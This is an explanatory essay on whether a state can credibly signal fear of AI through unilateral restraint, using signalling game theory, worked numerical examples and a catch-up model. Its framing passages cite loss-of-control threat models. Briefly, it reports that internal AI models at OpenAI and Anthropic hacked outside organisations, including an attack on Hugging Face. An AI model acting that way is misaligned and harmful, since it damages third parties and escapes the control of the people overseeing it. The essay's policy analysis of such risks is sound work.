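# Unilateral AI restraint as a signal of fear, and the risk that a rival exploits it

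## Why a government's fear of AI is hard to believe

Unilateral AI restraint is a limit that a state places on its own development of advanced AI without a matching limit on its rival. The two states usually discussed are the United States and China. A government might adopt such a limit to give safety research time to catch up, or to convince a doubtful rival that it really thinks a race to advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. Slowing down can prove this only if the state gives something up, and the rival may be able to take what it gives up.

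### What a government might fear

The fear in question is mostly of losing control, meaning that an AI system acts against its builders' wishes and they cannot stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two ways in which one state's hurried bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) endangers every other state. That state may lose control of its system, which puts everyone at risk, or it may keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. A government can fear either outcome without fearing the other, and only the fear of losing control is a fear of the technology itself.

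Racing makes loss of control more likely, because each side has a reason to build the system before it can adequately control it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would overpower a great power's armed forces. If so, a superintelligence that nobody controls would be a mortal danger to the state that built it. They take no position on how likely this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that loss of control could be far worse than two older dangers of arms races, losing the race and provoking a war that might turn nuclear.

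A government's fear of AI is hard to believe partly because nobody has measured the probability of catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a full-speed run of 18 months from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way, with 25 percent as a lower case. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example and presents it as a scenario input, not an estimate. A rival can count missiles or data centres, but it has no comparable way to check whether a government privately believes the chance is 75 percent, 25 percent or nearly zero.

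Recent events have made fear of AI easier to believe in general. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), reports that the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to slow the automation of AI development. The think tank also thinks China's leaders have a reason to be afraid, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

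### Why the rival's belief matters

Call a state *fearful* if it thinks that racing to advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and *unafraid* if it does not. The two kinds of state rank the outcomes of a race differently. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assign illustrative payoffs to "benign" and "hostile" states that fit the AI case reasonably well once "holding back" replaces "cooperating":

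| Outcome | Payoff to a fearful state | Payoff to an unafraid state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −1 | −1 |

The unafraid state should race whatever the rival does, since it gets 2 rather than 1 if the rival holds back and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races. A game between two such states is a prisoner's dilemma. The fearful state would rather both held back than win alone, but it still does worst if it holds back alone. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and racing is worth *p*, so it holds back only when *p* is above one half. Two fearful states that each expect the other to race will both race and get 0, although both would get 2 if they held back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and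 they think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

So a fearful state has a strong interest in convincing its rival that it is afraid. If the rival doesn't believe it, the race can continue even when both governments are afraid of it. Stopping alone would not remove the danger, because the rival's system could also escape control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a pessimistic view in September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His statement is about *p* and is compatible with any level of fear.

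In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether a joint moratorium serves a state's own interest depends on the cost of losing control. Gan is less confident that shared fear is enough to secure one. In Gan's model, both countries gain from mutual restraint, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium (an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing course alone). Convincing a rival that the fear is real may well be necessary for a joint slowdown, but not enough.

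### Why words do not settle it

A government that fears AI can simply tell its rival so. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning statements that affect the speaker only through the listener's response. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant named Sally to explain when it works. An employer has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an undemanding job that suits a less able one, but doesn't know which kind of worker Sally is. If the undemanding job would bore an able Sally and the demanding job would overwhelm a less able one, the employer can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer has trouble monitoring performance, Sally wants that job whether or not she is able. She would claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the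 claim.

A government that professes fear of AI is in the second situation. In the table above, both kinds of state do better when the rival holds back. The fearful state most wants a joint stop, and the unafraid state can win unopposed. Either could therefore announce that AI is terribly dangerous and that everyone should slow down. Farrell and Rabin think that a sensible listener takes such words at their usual meaning and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" If the speaker leads the race, the rival can easily suspect that it wants to win unopposed.

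Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The Center for American Progress quotes a CCTV post demanding that Washington show American companies are held to any rules before it proposes them to China. Chinese statements of concern about AI invite the same doubt. President Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay "always under human control", and an American official could wonder what he hopes to gain by it.

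A government's other statements, and the behaviour of its companies, make its professed fear even harder to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, which weakens any warning it gives about the danger. American companies make most of the decisions about frontier development, and they compete hard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Analysts who think this way would take every new American model as evidence that Washington is not afraid, no matter who decided to build it.

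Farrell and Rabin show that talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap, and they note that people lie less than the theory predicts. Neither government wants to lose control of AI, so each should be able to learn something from what the other says. But they can learn less as the reward for deception grows, and a clear lead in advanced AI could be a very large reward.

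### Costly signals, separation and pooling

The usual remedy is a *costly signal*, an act that a state with different beliefs or aims would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) brought the idea into the study of international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts the costs into four kinds, according to when the sender bears them and whether they depend on its later actions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four kinds to AI policy.

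In Farrell and Rabin's example, the better-paid job is worth 2 more than the other job to an able Sally, but only 1 more to a less able Sally. Suppose the employer gives it to anyone who finishes a gruelling and otherwise useless course, and that taking the course lowers either Sally's payoff by 1.5. Only the able Sally enrols, so the employer can tell from the certificate who is able. This outcome is called *separation*. If the course lowers her payoff by only 0.5, the less able Sally enrols as well, which is called *mimicry*. The result is *pooling*: both kinds behave alike, and the employer learns nothing from the certificate. If the course lowers either Sally's payoff by 3, neither enrols, and the employer again can't tell them apart.

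The course sorts the applicants because its price is more than the job is worth to one and less than it is worth to the other, not simply because the price is high. A limit on AI development could similarly separate fearful states from unafraid ones, because a fearful state believes it gives up less by slowing down. An unafraid state gives up a prize it expects to win and enjoy, while a fearful state gives up something it expects to end badly anyway. Any attempt to signal fear by limiting one's own AI development relies on that difference.

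### Three messages that restraint could carry

A rival that sees a state slow its AI programme could take this to mean "we fear this technology", "we do not mean to attack you", or "we would not use a decisive advantage against you". These messages are easy to confuse, and different evidence supports each.

In international relations scholarship, *reassurance* means signalling to another state that you do not mean to attack it. The standard signals are military. Yoder and Haynes list lower military investment, passing up easy chances to expand, and a preference for defensive weapons. An expansionist state gives up more by doing any of these than a peaceful one does. In *America First Meets Safety First*, AI Frontiers recommends this type of message, urging the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. A state could honestly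 send that message even if it had no fear of AI.

Patell and Guest discuss the promise about a decisive advantage. They use "restraint" for a policy under which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI that made this easy. Their definition does not include forgoing such AI, so a state could make the promise while racing at full speed to build it. They argue that the promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it might be so large that an aggressive state would feign restraint, wait for the advantage, and then renege. Leaders are also replaced, and power may change those who remain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly doubts that anything the United States does beforehand could bind it once the normal pressures of other states no longer apply.

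In the dilemma below, a government tries to convince a rival that it fears AI. This fear reveals little about the government's aims, since a hostile government can be terrified of losing control of AI and a friendly one can be relaxed about it. In one respect this makes the message easier to accept, because the rival need not trust the government's goodwill, only believe that it wants to avoid a shared disaster. But fear can pass, and a government that came to think its researchers had solved the control problem would have no further reason to hold back.

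One act can carry several of these messages, or none. Delaney considers a case in which the United States slows its AI projects because China threatens to sabotage them, and says Washington might then attribute the slowdown to its own safety worries. Outside observers could find it hard to tell whether the government was afraid of AI or had been coerced.

### The dilemma in five steps

With those terms in place, the case against proving fear through restraint runs as follows.

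1. Only a costly limit on a state's own AI development is credible evidence of fear.
2. For AI, the cost that matters is competitive position.
3. A rival can take the position that the restrained state gives up.
4. A rival would want to take it.
5. So a limit that would convince is too dangerous to adopt, and a limit that is safe to adopt proves nothing.

Step 1 follows from the Sally example, but there is a way around it. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown's CSET, argues in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress that honestly showing China what American developers observe, and what they are doing about it, is a powerful way to influence it. Her best example is the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rival that can check the evidence for itself doesn't have to trust whoever presents it. Such evidence could make the rival more afraid,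 but it would not show whether Washington had drawn the same conclusion and meant to act on it.

The reasoning behind step 2 is that a government that doesn't fear AI can easily make most other sacrifices. It can fund a safety institute or host a conference without giving up anything it values in the race. Patell and Guest note that today's large sums might look trivial after an AI-driven boom. Accepting a limit that requires no sacrifice also reveals little about whether a government is afraid. For example, the United States and China have each said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, observes that each side already favoured this for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement may be useful, but a government with no fear of AI would have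 made it too.

Gan supports step 3 with qualifications. A state that slows down alone faces *exposure*, the risk of losing its competitive position if the rival keeps going. A leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because the follower has less and less to copy as it closes in, but not indefinitely. Step 4 is the most contested. Bessent's remark assumes it. Katzke and Futerman would say it doesn't hold for any rival that understands the danger, since such a rival prefers a joint stop to winning alone. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If they are right, the dilemma is most severe against an unafraid rival, and a state deciding whether to slow down may not know which kind it faces.

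Even if the first four steps hold, step 5 follows only if no limit is both large enough to convince the rival and small enough for the state to survive. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, argued the same about military reassurance before anyone applied the argument to AI. Yoder and Haynes report that these realists call it the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, answers that reassurance is possible whenever trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, sees much less room for reassurance, arguing that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. In Sally's case, any price between 1 and 2 would have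 worked. Whether any limit on AI would work depends on how much more an unafraid state would lose by holding back than a fearful one, and on how much either can lose before the rival's gains become irreversible.

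## How large a sacrifice must be to convince, and how large it can safely be

A fearful state can escape the dilemma only if some slowdown is long enough that an unafraid state would refuse to copy it, yet short enough for the fearful state to bear.

### A worked example

The example below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the argument. They are not estimates, and no source proposes them.

Suppose winning the race to advanced AI is worth 100 to both a fearful state and an unafraid one, or nothing if the race ends in catastrophe. Each month of slowing down lowers a state's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The fearful state puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, so a win is worth 60 to it on average, and it loses 2 percent of 60, or 1.2, for each month it slows down. The unafraid state puts the chance at 5 percent, so a win is worth 95 to it on average, and it loses 1.9 a month.

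Each state also gains something if the rival believes it is afraid. The fearful state hopes for a joint slowdown, which it values at 20. The unafraid state hopes the rival will relax while it prepares to race ahead, which it values at 10. The unafraid state loses 1.9 for each month it slows down, so it will copy a slowdown of up to 5.3 months (10 divided by 1.9). The fearful state loses 1.2 a month, so it would accept up to 16.7 months (20 divided by 1.2). Any slowdown between those lengths distinguishes the two, because only a fearful state would accept it.

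A state may be willing to slow down for longer than it safely can. If the rival continues at full speed and catches up after 12 months, a slowdown of between 5.3 and 12 months is both safe and convincing. If the rival catches up after 4 months, no safe slowdown is convincing, because an unafraid state would willingly slow down for that long too. These catch-up times are close to those in Gan's illustrative model, in which a follower six months behind catches a halted leader in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

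A larger reward for deception also leaves no period of restraint that is both convincing and safe. If fooling the rival is worth 30 to the unafraid state, it will keep up the pretence for 15.8 months. Restraint must last longer than that to convince, but a rival that needs 12 months to catch up will already have done so.

| Case | An unafraid state copies up to | A fearful state pays for up to | Rival draws level after | Safe and convincing range |
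|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5.3 months | 16.7 months | 12 months | 5.3 to 12 months |
| Faster rival | 5.3 months | 16.7 months | 4 months | None |
| Deception worth 30 | 15.8 months | 16.7 months | 12 months | None |

### Which assumptions carry the result

A slowdown could be both safe and convincing even if being believed were worth 20 to both states, rather than 20 to the fearful one and 10 to the unafraid one. The unafraid state would then copy a slowdown of up to 10.5 months, so one of 11 months would still convince and would still be safe. This works because the unafraid state loses about 1.6 times as much from each month of slowing as the fearful one does. With a 12-month deadline, no slowdown is both safe and convincing once deception is worth more than 22.8. Without a deadline, that limit would be about 31.7.

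Patell and Guest argue that deception is likely to be worth a lot to an aggressive state, because it gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack while it builds dominant AI. It will therefore accept any *sunk cost* (a loss that a state takes at once, whatever it does later) that a restrained state would accept, so a rival cannot use sunk costs to tell the two apart.

A slowdown differs from a sunk cost of this sort because the imitator gives up part of the prize it hopes to win. But that holds only if the imitator really slows down. Suppose secret work lets the unafraid state avoid half of the loss, so that it loses 0.95 for each month of pretending. It could then keep pretending for 10.5 months even if the deception were worth only 10. The rival therefore needs some way to check that the state is doing what it announced.

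The most fragile assumption in the example is that AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so that slowing down changes who wins but not the chance of catastrophe. Many people who fear AI also think a rival would be more careless with it. Suppose the fearful state puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent if the rival wins and 40 percent if it wins itself, and counts catastrophe as a loss of 500. Each month of slowing makes the rival 2 percentage points more likely to win, which adds 2 to the state's expected loss from that month and brings it to 3.2, well above the unafraid state's 1.9. The fearful state would probably also value a joint slowdown at more than 20, so there could still be a convincing range. But fear would no longer make slowing a smaller sacrifice, and a rival could not conclude from a refusal to slow down that the state was unafraid.

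However, the example leaves out any benefit from the slowdown itself. Suppose both states start with an 80 percent chance of winning and spend 12 months on safety research, which halves their own estimates of catastrophe. The fearful state's prospects fall from 48 to 44.8, a loss of 3.2 instead of 14.4. The unafraid state's prospects fall from 76 to 54.6, a loss of 21.4, because it sees little danger for the research to remove. A slowdown that a fearful government would find useful anyway is therefore much better evidence of fear than one that only wastes time, provided the rival has not overtaken that government by the end.

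The example also assumes that the rival knows all these values and that the state's beliefs do not change. A rival unsure whether deception is worth 10 or 30 would need to see almost 16 months of restraint, rather than 5.3, to be fully convinced. A state may also change its mind or its leader, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*, so even a perfect signal of fear in 2026 is only indirect evidence about the government of 2029.

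### How small steps can build trust

The model behind Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem has two thresholds of its own. As Yoder and Haynes describe it, two states play the game in the earlier payoff table twice. Each state is either benign (here, fearful) or hostile (unafraid), and knows its own type but not the other's. Both start with the same level of trust, *t*, the probability that the other is benign. They choose simultaneously, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The stakes differ between rounds, so the first round's payoffs are those in the table multiplied by a factor *α*.

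An unafraid state that holds back in the first round loses *α* compared with racing, whatever the other side does. But with probability *t*, the other side is a fearful state that now trusts it, and racing against that state in the second round gives a payoff of 2. An unafraid state will therefore fake restraint in the first round whenever *α* is smaller than 2*t*.

A fearful state expects the same second-round gain, 2*t*, but from mutual restraint instead of exploitation. Its first-round cost is lower. It loses *α* by holding back if the other races, but it gains *α* by holding back if the other does too, so its expected cost is *α*(1 − 2*t*). When trust is below one half, it will take the first step as long as *α* is smaller than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With trust of one half or more there is no upper limit. Stakes between the two values produce separation:

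| Starting trust | Smallest first step that an unafraid state refuses | Largest first step that a fearful state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1/20 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The largest safe sacrifice always exceeds the smallest convincing one, so in theory a state can always find a first step that is both safe and convincing. Kydd concludes from this that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and he applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance of the West. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At a trust of one in twenty, the first step must be worth between 10 and 11 percent of the main issue, and no government could measure its stakes that precisely.

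When the stakes fall outside the range, the signal fails in different ways. If trust is high and the first step is small, both kinds of state hold back at first, and the unafraid ones race in the second round. If trust is low and the first step is too small, unafraid states sometimes imitate fearful ones, and the imitation sometimes works. If trust is low and the first step is too large, everyone races from the start. In the model, two fearful states can also race in both rounds, whatever the stakes, because each expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, arguing that states with enough trust would coordinate on something better.

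Kydd's result is harder to apply to a state that slows down alone. In the model, the fearful state expects to lose less from the first step only because the other side might be taking the same step at the same time. If the rival is certain to keep racing during the first round, both kinds lose exactly *α* by holding back (a payoff of −1 instead of 0 in the table), and the range disappears. Yoder and Haynes state the underlying premise that both kinds lose equally when someone exploits their cooperation. A lone AI slowdown can still separate them, but only if fear makes the lost position less valuable, as it does in the worked example. The model gives more support to small steps that a rival has a real chance of matching at once.

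### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, the software paired players at random and assigned each player to be benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

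In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defected, and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. First-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times these amounts. Between rounds, players guessed whether their partner was benign or hostile, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and said how confident they were.

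Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment to favour cooperation, reasoning that a theory that fails under such easy conditions is unlikely to do well elsewhere. In the model, benign players should cooperate in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and under 14 of them, two benign players should always cooperate in the second round.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85 percent at the highest. Hostile players cooperated much less once the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated at about the same rate up to 0.6 and became noticeably more cautious above that. Players also raised their trust more after a partner cooperated at higher stakes. As a result, two benign players were most likely to reach cooperation when the first-round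 stakes were intermediate.

But pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round much less often than they should have. Their best rate across all levels of trust was just over 40 percent, at stakes of 0.6. With a starting trust of two thirds, it was 54 percent. With a starting trust of one third, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1, where the model has at least one value that should have let them identify each other.

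Benign players were often too cautious. They defected in 43.4 percent of the cases where, given how the other subjects actually behaved, cooperating in the first round would have earned them more. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating first was worth $0.91 on average and defecting first only $0.65. The benign players who defected also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, against 0.254 for those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's kind correctly 65 percent of the time, against 79 percent. Yoder and Haynes found no sign that players changed their behaviour with practice.

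These results imply that a fearful state has to make a larger sacrifice to convince a wary rival, which discounts what it sees, while the state's own officials may refuse sacrifices that would be worth making. Low trust makes both problems worse. In preliminary trials with a starting trust of one third, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the model implied, which suggests that distrustful players need to start with smaller steps. If Bessent's certainty that China won't pause is typical of Washington, American trust in Beijing is probably at or below the lowest level in the experiment.

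The participants were students, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may reason more carefully and so behave more as the model predicts. They still think their findings shift the burden of proof to those who are optimistic about reassurance. The participants also had an easier task than governments do, because they knew the exact payoffs and odds, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing knows what a month of AI development is worth to the other.

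### Patient imitators

The players in Kydd's model are as strong in the second round as in the first. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that models with this assumption make reassurance look easier than it is. While a rising state is weak, it has to cooperate with stronger states whatever its aims, because they can punish it. If its aims are hostile, it also has a good reason to hide them until others can no longer stop it. Its early cooperation therefore reveals little about how it will behave later.

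Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had not yet done much to challenge the American-led order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing. Even if China was friendly, it could do very little to prove it. The United States responded by hedging, competing with China to some degree while waiting to learn more.

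If advanced AI shifts power as much as its advocates expect, the gain from deception could be very large. An unafraid leader might slow down for six months, wait for its rival to relax, and then speed up. In the worked example, this is the case where deception is worth 30.

Unilateral AI restraint, or *self-binding*, has one advantage over the cooperation that Yoder describes. China's cooperation helped it rise, whereas a state that really stops developing AI also stops its own rise. A patient state that only pretends to be afraid therefore gives up more, provided that the limit covers whatever would make it stronger later. A government that paused the training of large models but kept building data centres could restart from a better position than the one it left, and an unafraid government might find that plan attractive.

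Yoder leaves room for reassurance when power is shifting. Formal models suggest that signals can still carry enough information to avert a preventive war between states with compatible aims. But when the shift is large, the signals often only partly distinguish these states from hostile ones, and costly competition short of war follows. A partial remedy is for the state receiving the signals to hedge whatever they show, so that a hostile state meets some opposition even if its deception succeeds.

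In the worked example, such hedging can create a range of convincing sacrifices where none existed. Suppose deception is worth 30 and the rival hedges enough to halve the value of being believed for both kinds of state. Deception is then worth 15, so an unafraid state would copy restraint lasting up to 7.9 months. A joint slowdown is worth 10, so a fearful state would accept up to 8.3 months. The range falls before the 12-month deadline, but it is narrow, and the fearful state gets only half the cooperation it hoped for.

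### Honest states pay too

Yoder's second objection is that an honest state may refuse to send a signal that demands a large sacrifice from honest and dishonest states alike. It may choose a smaller sacrifice instead, which a dishonest state can then copy. The standard military signals have this problem because they leave even a peaceful state more vulnerable to its rival or to a third country. Defensive weapons avoid it only where defence is distinguishable from offence and more efficient, and under those conditions some hostile states would choose them too.

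Yoder argues that arms control and economic interdependence must favour the other side to be credible. Even a hostile state would sign an agreement that improved its own relative position. The same applies to AI. A limit that slowed both countries equally would preserve the leader's advantage, and an unafraid leader might want it for that reason. To prove that it is afraid, the leader has to accept a limit that lets the follower narrow the gap. Such a limit may also let third countries gain on the leader, even though it was not trying to convince them.

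Honest states may also send no signal because another state is already carrying the burden. Yoder points to Britain in the late nineteenth century, which had trouble judging whether the United States shared its preference for an open world economy. The United States had high tariffs, but even a country that wanted open trade could have kept them while Britain sustained the system. A frightened follower in AI could likewise let the leader do the safety research and bear the burden of slowing down. Its failure to slow down would therefore be weak evidence that it is unafraid.

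### Why it is easier to prove resolve

States often need to prove that they would fight over something rather than give way, which is the opposite of proving that they are harmless. International relations scholars call this willingness to fight *resolve*. Yoder argues that resolve is easier to prove than good intentions, partly because a determined state can prove it with almost no sacrifice. Its leader publicly threatens to fight if the other side does not back down. A leader who then retreats looks weak or incompetent at home, and scholars call the resulting political damage *audience costs*. A determined state never suffers this damage because it means to carry out the threat, while a bluffing state risks suffering all of it.

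A promise of restraint works less well because many voters care more about their country looking strong than about keeping a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. Patell and Guest similarly doubt that American voters would punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Allies might punish the leader, but only if the country needs them and they could find other partners.

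Fear of AI could be a partial exception. Voters who are afraid of losing control of AI might punish a leader who resumed development, whatever they thought of the foreign rival. How much this would help depends on how many such voters there are and how they would react if the rival took the lead.

A state that sends troops to a disputed border spends money but becomes more likely to win if war comes. Quek calls such spending a *reducible cost*, because the state can recover some of it depending on what it does later. A state that would never fight gets little from the deployment. Most reassurance signals bring no comparable return, because they make the sender weaker. A slowdown spent on safety research comes closer, since it gives a fearful state something it values highly and an unafraid state something it hardly wants.

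Shifting power makes it easier for a rising state to prove its resolve but harder for it to prove its good intentions. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be at least as willing once it is stronger, so its rival has little reason to expect its resolve to weaken. One that cares little about the dispute will usually prefer to give way now, rather than pretend to be determined and risk a fight while it is weak.

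The difference also affects how a rival should interpret a small signal. Fearon pointed out that when a determined state loses nothing by making a threat, it will make the strongest threat it can, so a cautious threat suggests a bluff. That inference would be a mistake with AI restraint. Each additional month of slowing down is a further sacrifice for a fearful state, which also risks losing its lead if it goes on too long. It therefore has good reasons to choose a modest limit, and a rival cannot conclude from the limit's size alone that the government is only pretending to be afraid.

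## How long a state can slow down before it loses its position

In the worked example, a safe and convincing slowdown was possible when the rival needed 12 months to catch up, but not when it needed 4. A real government would want to know which figure is more realistic. In Gan's model, a state with a six-month lead can slow down for 12 months, twice the length of its lead, because the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

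### Why a follower slows as it closes in

A follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning progress it makes by drawing on the leader's work. One channel is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers, which have no better model to learn from, spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to reach a goal. A Chinese developer can avoid much of this computation by training on the finished American model's outputs. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

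In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It uses the term "drafting", borrowed from cyclists who ride behind others to escape the wind, for the ways Chinese labs benefit from following American ones. These include distillation, reusing efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, buying training data for far less a few months after it first went on sale, and stealing secrets.

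Copying is better for catching up than for overtaking. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, forbade its AI lab to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, one of his reasons was that copying Anthropic's Claude could keep narrowing the lab's gap with it but would hardly put the lab ahead.

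Gan turns this into a formula using two assumptions. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap *G* remains. If the leader stops completely, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. Adding the constant *a*/*δ* to the gap gives a sum that shrinks at the steady rate *δ*, so after *m* months

*G* = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δm*) − *a*/*δ*,

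where *G*₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. The follower draws level when *G* reaches zero. Solving for *m* gives the *catch-up time*:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was moving at *a* + *δG*₀ a month, so its lag in months was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

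*T*/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

With almost no diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, and the follower takes about six months to close a six-month lead. When diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, *u* is about 3.9, the ratio is 2, and closing the same lead takes 12 months. Over those 12 months, the follower gains two and a half months in the first three, but only about three quarters of a month in the last three.

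The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calculation, though, not a result. Gan takes both this and the lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan then calculates how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to hold. The answer is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. A fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as computing power ("compute") grows and as AI helps with the work, gives 81 percent.

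If the follower relies less on diffusion, it must be doing more of its own research to stay six months behind, and it catches a halted leader sooner. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, which allows a translation of the follower's research into a share of the leader's compute:

| Follower's own research equals what this share of the leader's compute would give | Share of its progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader |
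|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 81 percent | 12.0 months |
| About 7 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| About 18 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| 50 percent | None | 6.0 months |
| 100 percent | None | 4.4 months |

### Slowing without stopping

A leader can slow down without stopping. If it continues at a speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ* and stays there. The follower overtakes only if *v* is below *a*, the pace of the follower's own research. In the simple case above, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its original speed indefinitely without being overtaken, but the smaller gap would leave it less protected. At half speed, its lead would shrink from six months of progress to a little over two, and the time it could stop completely before being overtaken would fall from 12 months to about seven.

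In the fuller version, the leader keeps its lead if it devotes at least 0.86 percent of its compute to making models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. This minimum is so low because research speed is assumed to scale with the square root of research compute, so cutting that compute by a factor of 58 slows research by a factor of less than eight. Near the minimum, the leader needs 47 months to finish the run instead of the 18 it takes at full speed, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. In one case where the leader devotes only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

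A state can also lose the lead for a while and still finish first. Gan considers a leader that waits 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with the compute it has accumulated and finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead hurts the leader only if that lead is worth something in itself, for instance because the follower can use it militarily before either side finishes. A government that fears this will treat 12 months as its limit, while one that cares only about who finishes first could wait much longer.

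### The danger from a rival that keeps racing

Gan's simulation also estimates the chance of catastrophe. Using powerful models and training stronger ones both create risk, and safety research lowers both risks for every later model. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. A two-year joint pause lowers it to 7 percent, but the leader can't pause alone for that long without the follower overtaking it.

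A fearful leader could therefore have good reason to pause for a year even if its rival learned nothing from the pause. But the 80 and 29 percent figures apply only if the first country to finish removes the danger from both programmes, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If the follower's programme continues to completion, the figures are 99 and 94 percent, and pausing alone achieves little. A pause also helps less if the leader gives all its compute to customers for the 12 months and does no safety research. The risk is then still 71 percent, and the leader loses its lead.

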